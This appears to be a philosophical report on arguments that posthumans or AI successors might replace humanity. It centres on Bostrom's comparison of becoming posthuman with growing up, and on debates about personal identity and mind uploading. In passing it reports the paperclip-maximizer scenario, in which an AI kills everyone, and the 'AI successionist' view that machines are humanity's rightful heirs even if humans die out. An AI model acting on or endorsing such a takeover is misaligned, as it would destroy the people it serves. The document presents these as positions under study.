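# Arguments that posthuman successors should replace humanity, and the comparison with growing up

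## What posthumans, successors and replacement are

Some philosophers, roboticists and AI researchers hold that humanity in its present form need not last, and perhaps should not. In the milder versions, people use technology to grow far beyond their present bodies and minds. In the stronger versions, humanity hands the future to other beings, possibly machines, and may die out afterwards. Defenders often compare the change to a child growing up, parents making way for their children, or a young species coming of age. How much these comparisons tell us depends largely on who survives the change, which the everyday words "human" and "extinction" tend to leave unclear.

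### Posthumans and transhumanists

"Posthuman" has no settled meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, concedes that the word often causes more confusion than clarity, and then defines it anyway. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three general central capacities:

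- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in body and mind
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feeling to events and other people

A being needs only one of these capacities to count as posthuman. A man who is still in good health at 300 is posthuman on this definition even if his mind is unremarkable, whereas the best mathematician alive today is not. The definition doesn't mention species, ancestry or the material of the body, so a being that engineers assembled from scratch could also qualify. It also doesn't require a posthuman's life to be good. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and claims only that some would be very good.

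Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go far beyond present human capacities. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* sets out its political side: enhancement technologies should be widely available, individuals should have broad discretion over which ones they use on themselves, and parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner counts the desirability of becoming posthuman among the movement's key premises and describes the "transhuman" as an intermediate form on the way there. Taken at face value, none of these positions requires anyone to disappear. A transhumanist can want longer and cleverer lives for those who choose them and have no objection to others refusing enhancement. Critics dispute whether the movement's aims are limited to this.

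Posthumanism in the humanities is a separate body of work, despite the similar name. It is a criticism of human-centred thought. Posthumanists question the picture of the human being as a self-contained rational mind that stands apart from animals, machines and its own body. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles is a well-known example, and Bostrom notes that her concept of the posthuman is completely different from his. Posthumanists may well dislike transhumanism because they think it keeps this picture of the human being and only adds better technology.

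### Three routes to a successor

A successor is any being or population that takes humanity's place. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2023) uses the word just as broadly, for anything that comes after us. A posthuman is not necessarily a successor. For example, a single 300-year-old posthuman among eight billion ordinary people has not taken humanity's place. Replacement means that successors exist and humans no longer do. Successors can also arrive without replacement, if humans continue to exist alongside them.

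They can arrive, to begin with, because existing people change. This is transformation. Bostrom describes it in a vignette addressed to the reader. Your health improves, an ailment in your knee clears up, difficult material starts to make sense, and you give up television for the saxophone. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, having invented new art forms, and you talk with your friends in a language that has grown out of English and can express things no unaugmented human could think. Nobody has died in this story. If only some people take this route, the human species continues alongside them. If everyone took it, and the result no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, the species would have ended without a single death. (All this assumes that the 170-year-old is still you, and Bostrom has to argue for that.)

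Alternatively, the people now alive stay as they are and later generations differ. Torres imagines that genetic engineering produces a new species of posthumans within one or two generations, perhaps with brains linked to the internet and bodies that do not age, after which the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. This could happen without shortening anyone's life, if the last unmodified people lived out their lives and had no unmodified children. Torres also allows for an ending in which the posthumans coexist with "legacy humans". They might, for example, keep us in a pen like sheep, or in their homes like dogs.

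On the remaining route, people build their successors. In Torres's example, computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines, and *Homo sapiens* then dwindles until no one is left. The machines are a distinct lineage, not biological descendants of humans. Humanity's end might be gentle on this route too, but the route also includes the standard nightmare scenario of AI safety, in which an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities in all areas) is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. Machines replace humanity in both scenarios, but the two differ greatly for the eight billion people alive at the time.

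Mind uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind into a computer, is hard to classify. It is a transformation if the upload is the same person. If the upload is only a very good copy, someone has built a new being, and what happened to the original person is a separate and pressing question.

The end of human lives and the end of the human species are different things. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, much as one distinguishes dying from being dead. If humanity went extinct because everyone freely decided to have no children, people who object to extinction only because of the suffering and early death it brings would have no complaint. Those who think the absence of future people is itself a loss would still object, perhaps very strongly.

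### When a posthuman future counts as extinction

Torres's 2023 article also defines two types of human extinction, out of at least six that Torres distinguishes in the book *Human Extinction* (2024). Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, as the dodo did. Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.

If posthumans have spread through the galaxy and live splendidly, but no humans remain, then terminal extinction has occurred and final extinction has not. Someone who dreads terminal extinction would consider this future a disaster. Someone who dreads only final extinction would see nothing wrong with it and might consider it a success, though both could say they oppose human extinction.

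Advocates of successors also worry about some outcomes that are not final extinction. The paperclip machine is a successor, so if it kills everyone, the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres therefore adds normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have. The usual example is consciousness. Many people who would welcome machine successors think that a universe of machines with no inner experience would contain nothing of value.

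The terminology varies between sources. A comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses "terminal extinction" to mean that the population falls to zero for good and leaves no successors, which is close to what the 2023 article calls "final extinction". The comment uses "phyletic extinction" for the case where *Homo sapiens* turns into a posthuman species. This report uses the 2023 definitions from here on.

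The word "humanity" leads to the same disagreement. Philosophers use it in many ways, with no clear agreement on what it means, according to *'Humanity'*, a paper on the term's role in debates about extinction. Torres collects two broad definitions. Bostrom has used "humanity" for "Earth-originating intelligent life", while the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres also gives a minimal definition of extinction, in which at least one instance of humanity existed at some time and none exists at a later time.

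These definitions have odd results. If an AI killed every human being and survived, human extinction would not have occurred under Bostrom's definition, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth. Under Greaves and MacAskill's, it would depend on whether the AI counts as our descendant and has a moral status like ours. Neither definition implies that the killing would be fine, and Torres says it would still be a horrible catastrophe, only of a different type. There is also a fair case for defining humanity broadly, since our descendants would probably evolve into something else over a million years even without technology, and few people would call that a tragedy. But a broad definition lets someone promise to prevent human extinction without promising anything to *Homo sapiens*.

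Much of this literature uses the term "existential catastrophe" rather than "extinction", meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. If much of that potential lies in becoming posthuman, humanity could survive forever and still suffer an existential catastrophe by never changing. In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing any transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

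### Where the idea came from

The idea that humans might build their own successors is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the writer Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*, which treats the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primordial forms of mechanical life. The history *Babbage Meets Darwin* summarises Butler's argument that machines had developed far faster than anything in the animal and vegetable kingdoms, and his question about where the trend would end. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and predicted that humans would, over the ages, become the inferior race. He thought the machines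 would also be morally better than us, free of jealousy and avarice. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" against them, although an essay on the website Integral World suggests that he was being slightly tongue-in-cheek.

One chapter of J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) seriously considers most of the possibilities that later authors argue over. Bernal, a physicist, expected people to colonise space and replace most of the body with machinery, until their descendants were small sets of linked mental units with sense organs scattered over immense distances. He called the result "virtually a new species or several new species" and gave something like it about an even chance of happening. He also asked whether all of humanity would go along, and noted that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He guessed that scientists and those who thought like them,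 perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might split off from the rest. He saw forces against a split, since science must recruit talent from everywhere and scientists feel loyal to mankind, but he expected these to weaken with time. After a split, there might not be room for both types, in which case the better-organised beings would reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense". Or the new beings would move to space and leave the Earth to the old mankind as a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would never notice.

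In *Transhumanism* (1957), the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His means were mostly social: better education, more beautiful towns, a population policy and techniques for spiritual experience. He did not mention mechanical bodies or artificial successors, but he ended by predicting a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct early human. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* traces the modern, technological sense of the word to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute, decades later.

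### Three comparisons with growing up

"Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom's 2008 paper, compares becoming posthuman to growing up. A child gains enormous powers of thought and feeling, loses a few abilities, and becomes very unlike the infant it was, yet we think growing up is good for the child. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that an equally deep change could be good for an adult, and that the adult could survive it. He also suggests that present humans may be poorly placed to see what is worthwhile in posthuman life, as small children are with adult life.

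Another comparison casts humanity as the parents and its successors, usually machines, as the children. It is meant to show that being outdone and outlived by one's children is not tragic and may even be a source of pride. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his book on the subject *Mind Children*, and Torres quotes him on a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", a prospect Moravec found cheerful. Advocates of AI successionism also speak of inheritance. They hold that artificial intelligence is humanity's rightful heir and should be allowed to take over even if humans die out. Torres also uses the family comparison, describing an AI that kills its makers as committing parricide.

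The comparison with adolescence likens the human species to a person growing up. Humanity's past stands for the early years, and the far longer future it might have stands for adulthood. Toby Ord, MacAskill and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, all use some version of this comparison. It is meant to show that most of humanity's life could still lie ahead, and that a species with great new powers, like a teenager with a car, needs to get through a dangerous period before it can enjoy them. Huxley came close to this in 1957, when he moved from the egg cell, a "mere speck of potentiality" that has to develop into a person, to the unrealised possibilities of the whole human race. Individual people are born and die throughout, as they always have, and the comparison leaves open whether the grown-up species would still be *Homo sapiens*.

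## Bostrom's argument that becoming posthuman is like growing up

Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to growing up mainly to answer the worry that a posthuman life, however splendid, could not be splendid for someone who would no longer exist by the time it arrived. He had been circulating the 2008 paper since 2006. The comparison also appears in his *Letter from Utopia* (2007), in which a possible future self sets the reader a challenge of self-transformation: "To grow up." In the letter it is mostly encouragement, but in the paper it is a step in an argument, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

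### Two theses and five levels of objection

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and also that it could be very good for us to *become* posthuman. On the second point, he claims only that becoming posthuman in certain ways could be good for most people now alive, which leaves room for exceptions. By "good" he means good for the person who lives the life, not useful to others. He doesn't mean that posthumans would have a higher moral status, since he assumes that they and humans would have the same status.

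He then sorts the possible objections into five levels:

- Level 0: nobody can create posthumans.
- Level 1: the attempt would be too risky, too expensive or too psychologically distracting.
- Level 2: the social consequences would be bad, for example inequality, discrimination or conflict between humans and posthumans.
- Level 3: posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- Level 4: posthuman lives might be as good as ours or better, but it would still be bad for us to become posthuman, or to create posthumans.

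The paper addresses only levels 3 and 4. Bostrom sets aside feasibility, cost, risk, side effects and social consequences, though he agrees that they matter for what we should do all things considered. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still oppose every available enhancement project, perhaps because the surgery is dangerous or only the rich could afford it. The comparison with growing up belongs to level 4. In making it, he assumes that posthuman life would be worth having, which he argues separately.

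### Bloggs and Haydn

Even if the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than Joe Bloggs, an invented ordinary man, and Bloggs agrees by his own standards, it doesn't follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs. Bostrom imagines a process that gradually turns Bloggs's body and mind into Haydn's. By the end, Bloggs must have lost all his memories, goals and particular skills, and his entire personality. If those are what make him Bloggs, he no longer exists to enjoy Haydn's life, and if his old life was worth living, the process may well have been bad for him.

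The worry is about numerical identity, which means being the same individual. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes it from qualitative identity, or exact likeness. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. People who wonder whether they will survive something are asking about numerical identity. A man who expects marriage to make him "a different person" expects to change qualitatively but still exist.

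Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman need not resemble becoming Haydn, because a person can gain new capacities while keeping her memories, goals and skills, and much of her personality. For healthspan, the easy case, he imagines that a scientist will permanently disable the ageing processes in his cells while he sleeps. He might fear that the procedure will fail and he won't wake up, but it would be odd to fear the same result from its success. The mere prospect of many more years doesn't end a person either. A prisoner with one day to live who receives a pardon and can now expect forty years has 14,610 times as long to live, but he is still the same person and is delighted by the change.

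Cognition and emotion are less clear-cut, as Bostrom admits. Whether someone could become radically cleverer or more musical and survive depends on the details. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when the change meets seven conditions:

- (a) it adds new capacities or strengthens old ones, without sacrificing any
- (b) it happens gradually, over an extended period
- (c) the person freely and competently chooses each step
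- (d) the new capacities don't prevent her from exercising the old ones from time to time
- (e) she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions
- (f) she keeps many of her old relationships and social connections
- (g) the change fits her life story and her conception of herself

Condition (g) concerns narrative identity, the life story and self-conception through which a person understands who she is. Bostrom doesn't treat the seven conditions as strictly necessary. He thinks enough of a person's identity could survive even if some of them fail, and he objects to holding technology to a stricter standard than we apply to migration, a change of career or a religious conversion. Condition (f) is already somewhat in doubt quite early in his own vignette, when the newly improved reader gives up weekends in the pub with old friends for new friends with more serious interests.

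A person might survive the change and still have good reason to refuse it. In another of Bostrom's examples, Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her strongest wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might then be bad for Mr Bloggs overall. He regards this as a special case, because few of us have commitments that rule out becoming posthuman, and a posthuman could complete most of our projects better than we can.

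Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, describes a more common version of the problem. Radical enhancement might leave us able to honour our commitments but remove our desire to do so. He suspects that most parents would find it as chilling to learn that they will soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they will soon be unable to protect them. Greater ability wouldn't solve this problem. Condition (e) addresses it better, but it requires only that "many" basic desires last, and these might not include parents' desire to care for their children.

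### Glannon and the 200-year life

Some philosophers think that even plain life extension threatens identity. Walter Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argues that a life much longer than today's would be undesirable because it would severely weaken the links between a person's past and future mental states. He thinks personal identity and our concern for our future selves both rest on these links. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarises this argument as the claim that extending our biological lives would not extend our psychological lives to match. Glannon also worries that longer lives would lower everyone's quality of life, which is a level 2 objection.

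Bostrom reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. A person has a self-interested stake in a future stage of her organism only if psychological links join it to her present stage, either because it remembers her present life or because her present projects reach that far ahead. These links cannot span 200 years or so. Therefore the being who is alive after 200 years is not her, in the sense that would give her a selfish reason to want it to exist. *What sort of person could have a radically extended lifespan?* restates this very strong conclusion as the claim that life-extension technologies of this kind cannot coherently be desirable for persons like us.

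*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Two points in a person's life are *connected* when direct psychological relations hold between them, such as the relation between an experience and a later memory of it, an intention and the later act, or two expressions of one lasting character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. Two points are *continuous* when a chain of these direct relations links them. For example, a woman may remember nothing of a certain Tuesday in her childhood, so no memory connects her to it directly. But if she remembered Tuesday on Wednesday, Wednesday on Thursday, and so on until today, her memory is still continuous with it.

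Some invented figures show how far apart the two relations can drift. Suppose that 90% of a person's direct links to her present self survive each decade. After *n* decades the share that remains is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. That gives 59% after five decades and about 17% after seventeen, by which time she has lived 170 years beyond the starting point. Five-sixths of the original links have gone. Yet each decade is joined to the next as firmly as any other, so the chain is unbroken. The results depend heavily on the rate:

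| Links that survive each decade | Left after 5 decades | Left after 17 decades |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 84% |
| 90% | 59% | 17% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.2% |

If survival requires only continuity, the same person is alive in every row. Glannon judges survival by connectedness, so he would say that very little of her is left in the lower rows. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes what matters on Parfit's view as Relation R, a combination of connectedness and continuity. On that view, it would be reasonable to care about one's self 170 years from now, but less than about one's self next year.

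Bostrom has several replies to Glannon. He can already conceive of projects that would take him hundreds of years, so intentions can reach that far. Old people often remember early adulthood quite well, which suggests that links don't fade at a constant rate. A memory that has lasted thirty years may well last another thirty. Better memory is also one of the proposed enhancements, and it would move a person from a lower row of the table towards the top one.

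Bostrom also replies that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up. Adults don't remember what it was like to be a small child, and small children have no plans that reach decades ahead. This reply seems to defeat the claim that a future isn't worth having if our psychological links to it are weak. It doesn't refute the more modest, Parfitian claim that we may care less about such a future, since a woman can prefer living to 200 over dying at 80 and still care rather little about her 199th year. Bostrom doesn't need to deny this, because he says a posthuman healthspan could be desirable even if we could not remain the same person over several centuries.

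### The maturation argument

Bostrom then generalises the point about children so that it applies to every theory of identity. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Growing from an infant into an adult is a radical change. The child gains vast cognitive powers, its emotions develop, and it loses some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent.
2. Some ways of becoming posthuman would be no more profound a change than growing up.
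3. A criterion of identity is either generous enough that the child survives growing up, or so strict that it does not.
4. On a generous criterion, a human who becomes posthuman in one of these ways survives too, since the change is no greater.
5. On a strict criterion, neither the child nor the human survives. But it is not bad for a child to grow up, so breaking identity in this strict sense is no misfortune.
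6. Therefore, on either kind of criterion, concern about identity gives no reason to think that becoming posthuman must be bad for the person.

Bostrom adds that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would easily recognise failing to do so as a misfortune, just as we now see it as a misfortune when a child fails to develop normal adult capacities.

The argument is attractive because Bostrom doesn't have to say which theory of identity is correct, a question philosophers have not settled in three centuries. Whatever the standard is, he applies it to a child growing up before he applies it to a human becoming posthuman.

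Premise 2 is plausible for the milder cases. The 300-year-old posthuman with an unremarkable mind has changed less since his thirties than he did in his first five years. The premise could even hold for the 170-year-old in the vignette. Suppose an adult keeps 5% of the direct links to the toddler she was (another invented number). If 90% of the links survive each decade, she would take about 280 years to drift that far from her present self. If 70% survive, she would take less than 90. Nobody knows which rate would apply to radical cognitive enhancement. For the most extreme possibilities, such as a mind a million times faster than ours, it is hard to see why the change would be as small as growing up.

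But counting lost links ignores how much the person had to lose. An infant has hardly any memories worth keeping, no projects, no promises and no view of what its life is about. A thirty-year-old considering becoming posthuman has all of these. Growing up also fails several of Bostrom's seven conditions. It is gradual, as (b) requires, and the child usually keeps its family, as (f) requires. But no infant freely and competently chooses each step, it keeps almost none of its memories, and it has no life story for the change to fit. This helps Bostrom in one way, because it shows that a change can fail several of the conditions and still be very good for someone. It also suggests that growing up does the child little harm because an infant has so little to lose, which isn't true of an adult.

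Parfit describes an adult who sees ordinary change as a threat. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that *he* has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self. In middle age he does ask, and he might well call the change in himself maturity. His wife may feel that giving in would betray the young man she married.

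Parfit's Russian changes far less than an infant does in growing up, and physically he remains the same man. Even so, his younger self had a reason to resist the change, because it would destroy something he regarded as essential to who he was. Bostrom can fairly reply that the Russian, like Mr Bloggs, is an exception, and that condition (g) excludes such cases. But then the comforting judgement about children doesn't automatically extend to adults, because whether the change is a loss for an adult depends on what that adult cares about.

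### Amount of change and kind of change

Under many criteria of identity, a thing can survive an enormous change of one kind but not a small change of another. These criteria don't fit on the single scale that premises 3 and 4 rely on, which runs from generous to strict according to how much change each criterion tolerates. Parfit compares a butterfly with a painting. A Camberwell Beauty remains one organism as it changes from egg to caterpillar to chrysalis to butterfly. But an artist who repaints his self-portrait as a portrait of his father destroys the self-portrait, even though the two pictures look far more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do.

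The same holds for people on one well-known view, which Parfit calls the Physical Criterion. A person today is the same person as someone in the past only if enough of the earlier person's brain continued to exist and is now her brain, and this continuity has not branched. A child who grows up meets this criterion, and so does a man whose doctors keep his brain young for three centuries. Someone whose brain a surgeon has replaced with silicon does not, even if she wakes with all her memories and opinions intact. The criterion is not unusually strict, but it implies that a person would not survive at least one way of becoming posthuman.

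So the step to premise 4 only works for changes that resemble growing up in the relevant respect, which on the Physical Criterion means keeping the brain. Bostrom can accept this restriction with little change to his thesis, since he claims only that *some* routes to posthumanity would preserve identity. The restriction is a bigger problem for transhumanists who want to live in computers.

Premise 5 also has a difficulty. Nobody mourns the infant when a child grows up, but presumably that is because everyone assumes the infant has survived. On the strict criterion, the infant has ceased to exist and someone else has received the benefits of adulthood. It is a little unfair to apply a judgement that people formed while assuming survival to a case where we have assumed there is none. Bostrom's best response is that the calm judgement about children is much firmer than any strict theory of identity.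 If a theory implies that growing up ends a person, the kind of identity it describes isn't worth worrying about. This is persuasive, but it moves him close to Parfit's view that identity as such is not what matters, which is awkward for a transhumanist, as discussed below.

### If posthumanity were the normal path

Bostrom claims that if everyone normally became posthuman, failing to do so would seem a misfortune. That is probably true as a prediction, but whether it supports his argument depends on why we pity a child who never develops adult capacities. One possible reason is that the child has missed what is normal for its kind. In that case, a present-day adult who stays human has missed nothing, because staying human is normal for her, and Bostrom is assuming the path of development that his argument needs. The other possible reason is that adult capacities are very good to have. In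 that case, it doesn't matter what is normal, and imagining a world in which everyone becomes posthuman adds nothing to the argument. Bostrom would have to show directly that posthuman capacities are good, which he tries to do elsewhere in the paper.

What people would think of something if it were normal is also a poor guide to whether it is good. If members of a species normally lost the capacity for friendship at fifty and lived on, calm and solitary, until eighty, they might well pity the rare individual who still wanted company at sixty, but their pity, though sincere, would prove nothing about the value of friendship.

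Bostrom ought to prefer the explanation that appeals to the value of the capacities, because he rejects arguments from what is natural. He considers the objection that a clover would not benefit from growing into a rhododendron, and that likewise what is good for humans is a thriving *human* life. He replies that a clover has interests only in the metaphorical sense in which a clock "needs" winding, whereas a human being can literally be interested in things, including things outside her present way of life. The fact that a woman is a farmer implies nothing about whether she ought to remain one. He also says that human nature contains so much that is thoroughly bad that being natural is not even a weak reason in anything's favour. If so, the fact that becoming posthuman would be natural in some other world is no reason to do it either.

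In an earlier paper, Bostrom argued slightly differently, treating posthuman life as a continuation of ordinary human development. He suggested that ageing and death cut the development of human character short. If Beethoven and Goethe were still alive, lasting health might have let them keep growing as men and as artists, though they might instead have become rigid old grumps who talked only about the achievements of their youth. On this view, we call people mature at fifty partly because they don't live long enough to develop further. The argument supports longer life better than it supports new senses or a vastly enlarged intellect, since there is no evidence that Goethe would have developed those by staying healthy.

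### Uploading and the identity objections

Most of the published identity objections concern uploading, where a computer replaces the brain. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that the usual case for uploading rests on two incompatible views of what a person is. On the intuitive view, identity is a further fact beyond anyone's physical and psychological features, perhaps having the same soul, and a future person either is you or isn't. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, identity consists in continuities that come in degrees, and there may be no deep answer to whether the person who wakes up is you. Transhumanists say we should want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy what comes next, and Weir argues that this self-concern fully makes sense only on the intuitive view. But transhumanists also say we could survive uploading because a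 person is a pattern of memories and dispositions, which is the revisionary view.

This worry about self-concern is old. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, notes that opponents of such views have often claimed that these views would leave prudence without a basis, and cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler. Weir sharpens the worry with a case of double uploading. If a technician copies your mind onto one computer and destroys your brain, then the upload is you, according to the revisionary view. If she copies it onto two computers, the uploads can't both be you, because they are not identical to each other. Neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so you have ceased to exist. But it would be absurd to welcome one copy as survival and dread two copies as death, when each of the two is just as good as the single copy would have been. So whether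 some future person *is* you cannot be what matters. The comparison with growing up doesn't help with this case, because a child doesn't become two people.

The best reply to Weir probably comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom he discusses. Suppose a man loves cubes but is indifferent to square faces and six-sidedness, and then discovers that cubes just are six-sided solids with square faces. He should keep loving cubes and start to value what they are. Similarly, a person who learns that her survival consists in psychological continuity can transfer her self-concern to that continuity. Weir answers with a man who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, he may reasonably value it less. Whether a person is more like the man who loves cubes or the man who values amethyst depends on why she valued survival,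 and people may have different reasons. Weir himself would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than leave behind a digital replica that isn't him.

Gradual uploading might seem safer, and it looks more like growing up. As Weir reports, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons who replace 1% of a brain with silicon that does the same job, then another 1%, until none of the original is left. The patient surely survives the first step, since otherwise the everyday death of brain cells might be killing us without our noticing. Each later step is much like the first, and if the silicon supports consciousness, the stream of consciousness never stops. Weir objects that he could also survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon does the neurons' work, but that difference answers Weir's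 objection only if doing the same work preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to show.

Weir describes two further objections to Chalmers from Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi. First, Chalmers expects friends and family to accept the patient as the same person, but they would accept an indistinguishable replica just as readily. Second, consciousness could be present at every moment without belonging to one person throughout, since a new mind might have replaced the old one. A defender of uploading can fairly say that these objections make survival uncertain without showing that the patient dies. The defender can also reply, as Bostrom does, by comparing the patient to a child. We have no proof that a single subject has the unbroken stream of consciousness of an ordinary childhood, and nobody worries about that. But the patient, unlike an ordinary child, does not keep the same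 brain, which weakens this reply.

Michael Hauskeller, another philosopher, doubts that sameness of mental content would be enough. *Downloading Hauskeller* quotes his suggestion that different selves might "read" the same mind, as different people can read the same book. The commentary replies that two readers of a book don't have the same mental content, and that identical content is very hard even to imagine. This seems a good reply to the analogy, but the commentary also accepts Hauskeller's general point that content alone doesn't settle identity, and the objection needs only that point.

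Agar asks whether uploading would be a sensible bet, without trying to settle the metaphysics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that computers can think and that we will survive as programs. The philosopher John Searle believes that computers only manipulate symbols without understanding them, in which case uploading is suicide. Agar's "Searle's Wager" compares the outcomes. Someone who refuses to upload goes on living whether Kurzweil or Searle is right, and can still have any enhancements that leave her brain intact. Someone who uploads gets a greatly enhanced life if Kurzweil is right, but dies if Searle is. Agar concludes that even a person who is 80% confident in Kurzweil's view should refuse.

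Agar's conclusion holds only if the extra benefit of uploading is small or people are very averse to the risk. If death has a value of 0, a long life with an enhanced biological brain a value of 1, and a successful upload a value of *V*, then at 80% confidence uploading has an expected value of 0.8 × *V*, which is better than refusing whenever *V* is above 1.25. Agar argues that the extra benefit is small as we would judge it beforehand. Most people would take a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are equal, because the first million satisfies most of their desires. He also expects that medicine will offer extremely long biological lives before anyone can upload, so people would have a great deal to lose. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on guesses about what much cleverer people will want.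 Agar accepts that someone dying of an untreatable disease could rationally take the chance.

*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) follows a debate about the wager between Agar and the philosopher Neil Levy in the journal *AI and Society*. According to a summary published by IEET, Levy's main criticism is that Agar's principle of rational choice doesn't properly guide action. He remains agnostic about whether uploading would be rational. Bostrom has a simpler answer available. The wager is an objection about risk, which belongs to level 1, and it applies only to people who give up their brains. But one of Agar's observations is a problem for condition (b). Agar says that if Searle is right, gradual replacement would resemble Alzheimer's disease in a patient who never fails a test, because the implants would keep her performing normally while her conscious mind shrank. Replacing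 her brain slowly would not protect her, and she might never notice the loss.

Together, these objections leave Bostrom with a fairly cautious programme. Weir thinks that on either view of identity, transhumanists who want to survive should favour enhancements that change human nature as little as possible, and Bostrom's seven conditions give them further reason to do so. A person who insisted on keeping her brain and satisfying all seven could still become posthuman, at least by living in good health for several centuries, but she would probably remain recognisable to her old friends.

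### One person's development

The maturation argument is about an existing person who changes and enjoys the results, which is why growing up is good *for the child*. None of its premises applies if humans die out and other beings take their place, however well those beings live. If engineers build a population of machines while the last humans grow old without children, no human has become posthuman. Bostrom mentions creating new posthumans when he describes level 4, but his comparison with childhood only addresses people who transform themselves.

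Nor can anyone reach replacement by adding up individual cases. If every living person freely became posthuman and met the seven conditions, the human species might come to an end, and the argument would give each of them some reassurance. It would give none to a person who refused, and Bostrom expects that there may be such people, since his thesis covers only "most" of those now alive and his most favourable case requires free choice at each step. He also adds a proviso that people obtain their new capacities without deeply immoral means. (Comparing the whole species to an adolescent is a different argument, because the thing that grows up is then not a person at all.)

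A person might care about successors who are not her. In a passage that Weir quotes, Bostrom says that preserving personal identity "is not everything" and that we can value things other than ourselves. Someone could try to argue for replacement on that basis, but the argument would have to rest on the value of the new beings, not on the benefit to a growing child. Replacement is closer to the case of Joe Bloggs. If every Bloggs in a town died and a Haydn moved into each empty house, the town might contain better lives than before, but they would be the lives of different people.

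## The claim that humans judge posthuman life as children judge adult life

Someone who is sure she would survive becoming posthuman still needs a reason to want it, and Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman life "trails off" beyond the first steps. To explain why, he again compares us to children, as in the maturation argument, but here the comparison is about what we can know rather than who we would be. Children find it hard to understand romantic love, which many adults value very highly. A ten-year-old can follow the plot of a love story and still be bored by the romance. Bostrom suggests that we may all be like children in relation to the emotions posthumans could have, and may have no idea what we are missing until we can feel them.

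The comparison with children is a good answer to anyone who rejects posthuman life only because it doesn't appeal to them. A ten-year-old's boredom with love is hardly evidence against it. But a lack of appeal doesn't show that something is good, since ten-year-olds also see no point in smoking, and they are right. If we can't tell what posthuman emotions would be like, we can't tell whether we are wrong to be uninterested in them, as children are about love, or right, as children are about smoking.

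### The best judges

Bostrom therefore looks for better judges, and starts with what people already want. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Yet when asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without cigarettes, alcohol or stress, 64% said it would. This is odd, because the restrictions should make a long life less appealing. He suspects that the first question sounded like an idle game and the second like a practical choice.

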